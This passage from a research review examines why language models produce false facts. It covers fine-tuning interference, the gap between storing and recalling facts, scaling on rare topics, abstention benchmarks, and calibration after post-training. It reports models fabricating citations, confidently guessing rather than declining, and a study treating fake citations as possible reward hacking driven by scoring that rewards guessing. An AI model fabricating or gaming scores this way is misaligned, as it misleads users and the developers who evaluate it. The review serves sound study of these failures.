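$$\eta\,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the brackets measure the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, while the random code barely affects Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

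The evidence for interference is strong, but it does not fully rule out a habit of guessing. A model might learn to guess only about code-like names, and questions about real cities would not reveal this. Interference also does not easily explain why PaLM 2-S became worse at unrelated kinds of question, although the harm was smaller (the coefficient of $u$ was −3.0 instead of −8.3). The test gives little information about capacity, because a million choices of country come to about 8 million bits and a model of this size might hold 3 billion.

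Zucchet and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the feedforward layers store facts. When they fine-tuned a network on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns stayed stable, and a small network without attention forgot in the same way. Mixing old biographies into the new training text only partly prevented the loss.

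### Facts that models store but fail to produce

A wrong answer does not show that a fact is missing from a model. Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could answer four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse. To pass each test, a model had to get more than half of its gradable answers right over eight attempts.

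GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered directly. They still failed on 11–12% when they could write out their reasoning first. Fewer than 5% of all responses were evasive or only partly right, so most recall failures produced wrong answers rather than abstentions.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages, and it recalled 63.3% of those. For the most-viewed fifth, it had stored 99.5% and recalled 84.6% of those. Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from four options, so the link between the two names must have been present in some form.

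The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes four out of four. If the model passed each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, 99% of facts would count as stored and only 66% as recalled. Tests on the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. The distortion also cannot explain why GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of stored facts in the original direction alone.

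A model could pass the storage test by reciting the page, so a fact counted as "stored" may be memorised text instead of knowledge that is independent of its wording. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording and natural rephrasings, but neither included the long passage that came before the fact on the page.

These results are a reason not to assume that a model failed to store a fact on Wikipedia just because it gets the fact wrong. The results don't affect the argument about missing mass, because even the rarest facts in the test had a Wikipedia page.

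### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Writing out reasoning helps models recall simple facts, even when the question requires no reasoning. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it helped reasoning-trained models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table gives the accuracy of single answers on two sets of 1,000 factual questions.

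| Before answering | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler phrase | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Its own reasoning, keeping only attempts that recalled correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Meaningless filler produced most of the improvement in single answers. Some of this gain came from switching on a mode the model was trained to use, but repeating the filler phrase helped more than writing it once, so the extra computation also mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

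The content of the reasoning also helped. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong king without reasoning but the right one after listing the earlier kings. The researchers extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning, measured by how often at least one of many attempts was right.

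But a model can also fabricate the facts it uses as reminders. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of attempts gave a correct answer when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. This is partly because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but even among attempts at the same question, those with a false fact were less often correct.

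*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that current models do not reason as well as they can by default when answering factual questions from memory, and that training with rewards for correct answers can improve their reasoning.

### Removing duplicates or repeating facts

Developers remove duplicate documents partly because models are more likely to copy text that appears many times in their training data. But Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed hundreds of exposures to each fact to store as many facts as they could, so removing duplicates might also remove repetition that a model needs to learn facts.

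The conflict is smaller if the same fact appears in different words. Zucchet and colleagues gave each person many differently worded biographies and never repeated one. Suppose a hundred websites carry the same obituary, while a hundred newspapers each write their own notice about someone else. Removing duplicates leaves one exposure to the first person's birthday and all hundred to the second's. Removing them loses little about well-known people, but the copied obituary may be the only text about an obscure person. Repeating that text could teach the model to recite it without enabling the model to use the birthday in answering other questions. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding generated questions and answers to the training text, which would repeat the fact without repeating the document.

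Some work finds that models can memorise less and predict better at the same time. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), new training schemes led to lower loss on unseen strings and less memorisation of training strings than earlier methods of thinning out the data. But loss on unseen strings does not measure whether a model can recall an arbitrary fact, which requires some memorisation.

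*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* separates useful from useless memorisation by dividing the information a model holds about its training set into three parts:

$$I(W;S) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;B \mid \Theta) + I(W;K \mid \tilde{Z})$$

Here $W$ is the model, $S$ the training set, $\Theta$ the rules, $B$ the arbitrary facts, $\tilde{Z}$ the full set of true facts, and $K$ the subset that appeared in training. The last term is a record of which true facts appeared in training, which does not help to tell true from false.

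All three parts share the same limited capacity. Suppose a model has 10 bits for each arbitrary fact, but uses 2 for rules and 3 for the record of what it saw. With the remaining 5 bits, it must accept at least 1 in 32 falsehoods if it accepts every true fact. Without the record it would have 8 bits, and the minimum would fall to 1 in 256. The theory ignores wording, so it applies to verbatim copying only by analogy.

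Small transformers, with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, showed a similar competition when they learned arbitrary facts together with facts that followed from rules. Increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400, with the same number of training facts, made models of the same size accept more falsehoods about the arbitrary facts. Larger models were less affected. Part of the increase may come from the scoring. The cut-off for accepting a statement was the lowest score of any true fact, including facts derived from rules, so a single badly learned derived fact could lower the cut-off and cause more falsehoods to be accepted.

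Removing some facts from the training data can leave a model more capacity for the others. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* cites *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) as showing that such pruning can improve how a model uses its limited capacity for facts. This is consistent with the harm that junk biographies caused in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Pruning disadvantages users who ask about the facts that developers removed.

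## Model size, rare facts and error rates in large models

Models give worse answers about obscure subjects even when nobody has pruned their training text. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents containing the entity the question was about. Mallen and colleagues found in the same year that models' memory was reliable only for popular entities. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) review both results in *Predictable Confabulations*. However, in one family of models, each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy on rare facts by about the same amount, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* recounts.

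A larger model can repeat more popular myths and still invent fewer facts, such as people's birthdays. TruthfulQA, an older test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, asks questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. But a model that repeats a common misconception has learned its training text well and is copying an error from it.

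Researchers have since measured factual recall over a much wider range of model sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Many models now decline questions they cannot answer, so a model's accuracy no longer determines how many false answers it gives.

### Ten references on each of 24 topics

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex research catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. The automated service SourceVerify scored each reference by comparing its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with real records, and lowered the score for contradicted details. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a score for relevance to the topic to get a quality between 0 and 1.

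The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their results roughly follow

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ the number of works on the topic. The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Fits within single families explain 74–94%, though two of the four families have only three models.

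By this formula, a model with 405 billion parameters reaches a quality of one half on a topic with about 780 works. A model with 70 billion needs about 220,000 works, and one with 8 billion needs about 240 million, far more than any topic in the study has. A tenfold increase in size makes up for a topic being roughly 1,600 times rarer.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that their vectors overlap. Two random directions in $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A model recalls a concept if the concept's signal is stronger than the interference from all the others. More mentions strengthen the signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. This resembles the interference between similar names that Kaplan and colleagues found in fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues stress that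 their data fit this account but do not rule out others.

### From templates to obscure papers

The smallest models mostly filled in templates. Smith and colleagues could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. In its nine references on political science, the model listed one book, Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), eight times and changed the year each time. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. N-gram models fabricate in a similar way, by putting common words into familiar positions.

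Larger models more often found a real paper but could still get its details wrong. The table's last column is the remainder after the first two columns.

| Llama model | Fully verified | Unverified | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 13% | 15% |

The references in between include real papers cited with the wrong year, co-author or journal, and cases the service could not settle. A reader may accept a partly corrupted reference because a search for its title finds a real paper.

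Larger models also correctly recalled more obscure papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten dense models, the median citation count fell by a little more than half for each tenfold increase in size. This supports the role of frequency, measured here by citations rather than by the number of works on a topic. The true medians are probably lower, because about 10% of the papers had no confident match in OpenAlex, and these tended to be obscure.

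Models of the same size could differ greatly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, while Gemma 3 27B scored 0.22 with more than three times as many parameters as either. Written reasoning raised the score of Qwen3 8B but lowered the scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, so its benefit for short factual questions does not always extend to lists of references.

### How many parameters for the rarest topic?

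DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters.

Their printed coefficients give a lower figure. A quality of 0.90 requires $z = \ln 9$, or about 2.20. With $S = 32$, the topic contributes $0.46 \times 1.51$, or 0.69, so

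$$\log_{10}P = \frac{2.20 + 5.19 - 0.69}{1.48} \approx 4.52$$

which is about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion, parameters. Rounding of the coefficients could raise this only to about 35 trillion. For climate change, the same calculation gives 1.3 trillion.

Neither 33 nor 50 trillion is a reliable forecast. Both are about a hundred times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula. Changing the size coefficient by one standard error, with the others held fixed, changes the estimate to 18 or 66 trillion. The formula also predicts a score of 0.56 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the rural topic, well above the actual 0.43. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, and Smith and colleagues found that such models did worse than dense ones with the same total number of parameters.

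### What the reference study leaves open

The study is correlational, and larger and newer models often have better training data too. No one outside the companies that train the models can count how often a topic appears in that data. The number of works on a topic in OpenAlex is only a proxy for that count.

This proxy also reflects how many correct answers the model can choose from, as well as how often facts are repeated. A model asked about energy can name any ten of 8.6 million works, while one asked about rural school dropout has to recall nearly a third of the 32 in the catalogue. New papers on a topic also tend to add new facts instead of repeating old ones. The small coefficient of $S$ therefore does not show that repeating a particular fact has little effect.

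Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. His co-authors therefore ran the comparison with human reviewers and excluded his ratings. The service's results matched the reviewers' judgments in 94.4% of cases, and it never marked as real a reference that they judged fake. All 17 disagreements involved real papers that it had failed to confirm, and each of those references contained at least one mistake. The relevance scores came from Kimi K2, which was also one of the 38 models, but not one of the 16 in the main analysis.

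The prompt required ten references and no commentary, which discouraged answers such as "I don't know". The scores are therefore a better measure of the models' knowledge than of how often they would fabricate references if they could decline.

### Seven levels of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li, covers shorter facts, such as the year a museum opened or a computer scientist's field. Its 1,400 questions fall into seven levels of obscurity, and the main score is the average of the percentages answered correctly at each level. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token, as Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity measurements would suggest.

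Li used six models of increasing size to assign questions to levels, and dropped any question that a larger model got wrong and a smaller one got right. This partly builds in the link between size and accuracy, and probably makes it look tighter than it is. But size also explained 90% of the variance on SimpleQA, a factual test that did not select its questions this way, although only ten models had usable scores.

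Newer models do much better on reasoning tests than older ones of the same size, gaining about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On Li's obscure facts, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model released in 2026 therefore recalls about as many such facts as one of the same size from 2023. One would expect this if arbitrary facts take up a fixed amount of space while better training makes rules and skills more compact.

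*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) tested the first version of Li's paper, which he says he produced with coding agents in about four days. It confirmed the lack of improvement over time under every alternative analysis it tried, but it did not confirm the paper's size estimates for closed models. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, but correcting the scoring and removing ambiguous questions reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not yet estimate such sizes reliably, and the revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

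### Famous names and obscure dates

Answers to the same questions suggest that recall depends on how often the fact itself appears in a text, which can differ greatly from how often its subject appears. Li compared questions about the names and founding years of institutions and places, and measured their prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions.

| Wikipedia editions | Models recall the name | Models recall the year |
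|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

A text that mentions a famous bridge nearly always gives its name but rarely the year it opened. A subject's prominence therefore helps models much more with names than with dates. Models incorrectly answered 37–47% of questions about founding years but under 1% of questions about capitals. Almost any four-digit year looks plausible, so a model that has not learned the date can easily produce a convincing false one.

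At similar citation counts, models recognised 45% of computer scientists with distinctive names but only 23% of those with common East Asian surnames. Some text containing a common name is about other people who share it, so counting how often the name appears overstates how much a model could have learned about any one of them. These comparisons are again correlational, and many of the groups are small.

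### Training on a known set of facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) controlled the training data by training transformers from scratch on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of statements that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table. Each statement appeared once per pass through the data. After training, the researchers gave the models a subject and a relation and had them supply the object.

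An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that subject and relation. Errors on facts from the training set could not come from missing training data, nor from copying an outside source, since the models had none.

With a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training led to fewer errors. The smallest set had more than 6.5 million facts. After enough passes through the data, the largest model still made errors on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Getting close to the lowest error for a given size took at least 20 passes, far more than in ordinary pretraining. It also took a model about ten times larger than the usual rule for using computing power efficiently recommends.

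Lack of space probably does not explain the remaining 5%, since even at 1 bit per parameter the largest model could hold about 240 bits for each fact in the smallest set. Much of the error came from random sampling. Hron and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 1, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, which always selects the most likely token, the error rate fell to about 1.5%.

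When a question has several right answers, a model gives fewer of them at a lower temperature. Asked repeatedly for a track on an album, a model at temperature 0 names the same one each time, while a model at a higher temperature names more of the tracks but makes more mistakes. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces errors partly because the model makes fewer different claims.

More data made the models worse if their size stayed the same, because the amount to learn grew in proportion to the number of facts, and knowing one fact helped little with learning another. In ordinary text, additional documents also repeat known facts in new words, so this result does not mean that a chatbot should be trained on less text.

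Larger models did little better on facts about subjects outside the training set. No model's error rate on these facts fell below 50%, and the rate began to rise again after about 20 training passes. The models could infer or guess some of the missing objects, but not dates of birth or the names of tracks. A larger model therefore reduces errors caused by incomplete learning much more than errors caused by missing facts, as the theory predicts.

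Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise false answers. Larger detectors worked better on a given model's output, but the errors of larger models were harder to detect, even after accounting for their rarity.

### Why small models lose what they rarely see

Hron and colleagues show that size helps but don't explain how. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models learn from rare examples but lose what they learned by the time the next one appears.

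They began with a simple mathematical model whose size limits how many features it can keep. For feature $j$ of task $k$, the value of keeping it is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the task's share of the training data and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature helps on that task. The best model of a given size keeps the features with the highest values.

Suppose one task makes up 85% of the data and another 15%, and each has features with strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Weighted by these shares, the common task's features have values of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's first feature has a value of 0.15. A model with room for two features uses both for the common task, however long it trains. If it had room for a third, that feature would go to the rare task. The smaller model could represent the rare task, but doing so would raise its average loss.

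To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained transformers with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks. In one task, 100 tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. The researchers varied how often examples appeared, from about a thousand per batch of text to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they could also compare pairs they had not seen in training.

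For the same total number of examples, inserting 100 every 100 batches produced worse results than inserting one in every batch. Among the simpler models, small ones learned the rare task briefly each time it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks continued. Larger ones kept part of what they had learned and built on it the next time.

Interference from ordinary text during training may explain this. In a language model with 20 million parameters, adjustments from ordinary text often moved the parameters along the direction that mattered for the comparison task, which disturbed what the model had learned. With 1 billion parameters, these adjustments were almost independent of that direction.

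The tasks follow rules, so these results don't directly measure recall of arbitrary facts. But a model also has to retain some of what it learned from the first mention of a rare birthday until the second, which may come millions of documents later. If small models forget more between mentions, that would help explain why size and frequency both matter in the studies of real models.

### Knowing more and fabricating less

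A larger model can know more and still give many false answers, because it may guess when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates how much a model knows from how often it answers falsely. The test asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for declining, so a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

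The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which differs from the usual error rate. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it,

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This error rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly has a rate of 100%. One that answers 10 correctly and 45 wrongly, and declines the other 45, has a rate of 50%, although it gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

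The table shows shares of all questions, calculated from published scores by treating the net score as right minus wrong answers. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are from Jackson and colleagues, those for Gemini 3 Pro from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for GPT-5.5 from an April 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others because they are from version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

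| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions because it declined less often. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than Grok 4 and gave about as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers overall, because it answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong.

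The difference is clearest in the two newest models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on version 1.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answered about nine more correctly than Carbon and 17 more wrongly. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 24% of Fable 5.1's were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's.

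Size probably accounts for some of the differences in accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's early lead in accuracy might come from its 3 trillion parameters, a figure given by Elon Musk. But a small model can also avoid false answers. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 1% wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest.

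Tests that report only accuracy do not show this difference. On Google's test of factual questions without web search, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. On AA-Omniscience, however, Claude 4.5 Opus came second only to Gemini 3 Pro, with a net score of 10 to Gemini's 13.

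On Li's questions about obscure facts, models from the same company differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Of the questions it did not get right on the three most obscure levels, GPT-4.1 answered 98–99% wrongly instead of declining, while the small versions of GPT-5 answered only 3–4% wrongly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% overall, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. On the fifth level, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%.

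The newer Claude may still have stored many of the facts it declined to state, but its refusals alone are not enough to establish this. Because a model can decline to state facts it has stored, a lower accuracy score does not necessarily mean less knowledge. Models with similar knowledge can also fabricate at very different rates, depending on how post-training has taught them to respond when unsure.

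## From small base models to deployed systems

Most experiments that control a model's training facts use n-gram tables, small transformers or base models. Most people use assistants, which have gone through post-training and can often reason in writing or search the web. Applying the experimental results to assistants requires three premises:

- Fabrication comes from the training data, not from the architecture.
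- Base models are close to calibrated, so they have to fabricate when facts are missing from their training text.
- Assistants still answer from what they learned in pretraining.

Assistants sometimes fabricate much as base models do. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

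### Data and architecture

The strongest argument for blaming fabrication on the data is that when a text omits a fact, every model trained on that text lacks it. The lower bound on fabrication has no term for architecture, and Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction.

But the bound is only a minimum, and architecture can add errors above it. This seems to happen with references, whose monofact rate is probably too low to explain the invented ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that a poor model may be the cause, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text.

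A model can also give a wrong answer even when it has the facts it needs. Hu and colleagues wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist was meant. They also asked about the relevant facts separately, with web search switched off. Across 2,925 questions, the error rates of eight model configurations ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of these errors, the model answered the separate questions correctly.

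Hu and colleagues blame associations that are very common in pretraining text. When asked whether Fermi or Einstein is the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, a model may pick Einstein because his name and relativity so often appear together. The training data still matters in this explanation, but adding the fact to it would not help, because the model already has it. The first premise therefore holds for arbitrary facts that the training text lacks, but not for all fabrication.

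### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI based its finding that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated on two charts from 2023. The charts group the model's answers to multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave them, and show what share of each group was correct. The probabilities closely matched the shares of correct answers before reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to get higher scores for its answers, but not afterwards.

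Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found the same change in newer open models. They compared five base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Their measure of confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

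where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ the total number, and acc and conf the group's accuracy and average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The table gives each figure before and after post-training. The middle column, calculated from the published counts, covers only answers with a confidence of at least 95%.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
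|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% → 42% | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% → 38% | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55% → 46% | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% → 48% | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 43% | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

A calibrated model that is at least 95% confident in its answers would be wrong at most 5% of the time. All five base models met that standard, and none of the post-trained ones did. But the measure overstates confidence in long answers. A four-token answer in which each token has a probability of 95% counts as 95% confident, although the whole answer has a probability of only 81%.

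Part of the change comes from the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in this format. Huang and colleagues also tested three post-trained models without it, and counted how many wrong answers the models gave with at least 95% confidence.

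| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They attribute most of the increase to the changed parameters, but their counts do not support this. Without the chat format, only 51%, 15% and 34% of the increase remains. The counts also depend on the set-up. In the main comparison, the post-trained Qwen3-8B made 1,768 such errors instead of 924. That there was an increase is therefore much more certain than its size.

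Other work points to the wording and format of the prompt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rephrasing than its base model.

Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated, because a calibrated one would have to fabricate. They mean calibration to the source text, which can differ from the match between confidence and accuracy that Huang and colleagues measured.

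A calibrated base model asked for a stranger's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365, pick one and almost always be wrong. Post-training can prevent this fabrication by moving the probability to "I don't know". It can also move the probability to one wrong date, in which case the model still fabricates but no longer has the low confidence that might have exposed the fabrication. Both changes make the model miscalibrated, and the lower bound subtracts miscalibration, so it guarantees very little about assistants.

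### What remains from pretraining

A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that post-training can hide gaps in knowledge without filling them. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They asked each question once unchanged and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should therefore make its best guess.

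| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When asked the plain question, o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both had to guess, their error rates were nearly equal. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers GPT-5-mini gave was right, so it had lost few correct answers by declining. This supports the third premise but also limits what follows from it. Results about missing facts are better evidence of what an assistant would get wrong if it had to answer every question than of what it gets wrong in ordinary use.

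Post-training can also make fabrication more common. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve versions of open models, taken before and after various stages of post-training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for post-trained ones. The post-trained models also cited more works, which gave them more chances to invent one.

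Naboulsi then changed only the prompt given to each model. Asking for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models but lowered it in the first three base models, though it rose in a fourth, added later. A control prompt that asked for an equally long answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. The language model that checked the citations sometimes failed to confirm real works, so some of the rates are too high. Even so, a base model's fabrication rate is a poor predictor of the rate in the assistant built from it.

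### Training a model to abstain

How often a model fabricates can depend more on how readily it abstains than on what it knows. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species. The prompt told them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. No model could have learned anything about these species, yet the fabrication rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Size does not explain the whole range, since the larger GPT-5 had a slightly higher rate than GPT-5-nano, at 2.5%. A low fabrication rate is useful only if the model also recognises real species.

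Researchers can train a model to abstain, as Gekhman and colleagues did with "I don't know" answers. Newer approaches include *I-CALM* (2026), which encourages a model to abstain without changing its parameters, and *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to estimate its confidence both before and after it reasons. The estimates made before reasoning can collapse to a few values early in training, because every attempt at a question has the same target.

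Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer over another, and it can keep widening the gap between the two even when the model has no basis for either. Huang and colleagues limited that gap in Mistral-7B, which reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary preference training while maintaining scores on general reasoning tests.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication persists partly because of how developers test models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while declining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average even when a model is asked for a stranger's birthday and has a one in 365 chance of being right. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models,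 so they may favour models that guess.

WildBench is the only benchmark in Kalai and colleagues' survey that gives any credit for "I don't know", but even it may favour guessing. Its instructions use a scale from 1 to 10. An answer that does not help the user solve the problem, which may include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

They propose taking away $L$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

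$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50%, 75% or 90% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, the value in the 2026 version.) Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question and applying it to existing benchmarks instead of creating another specialised test.

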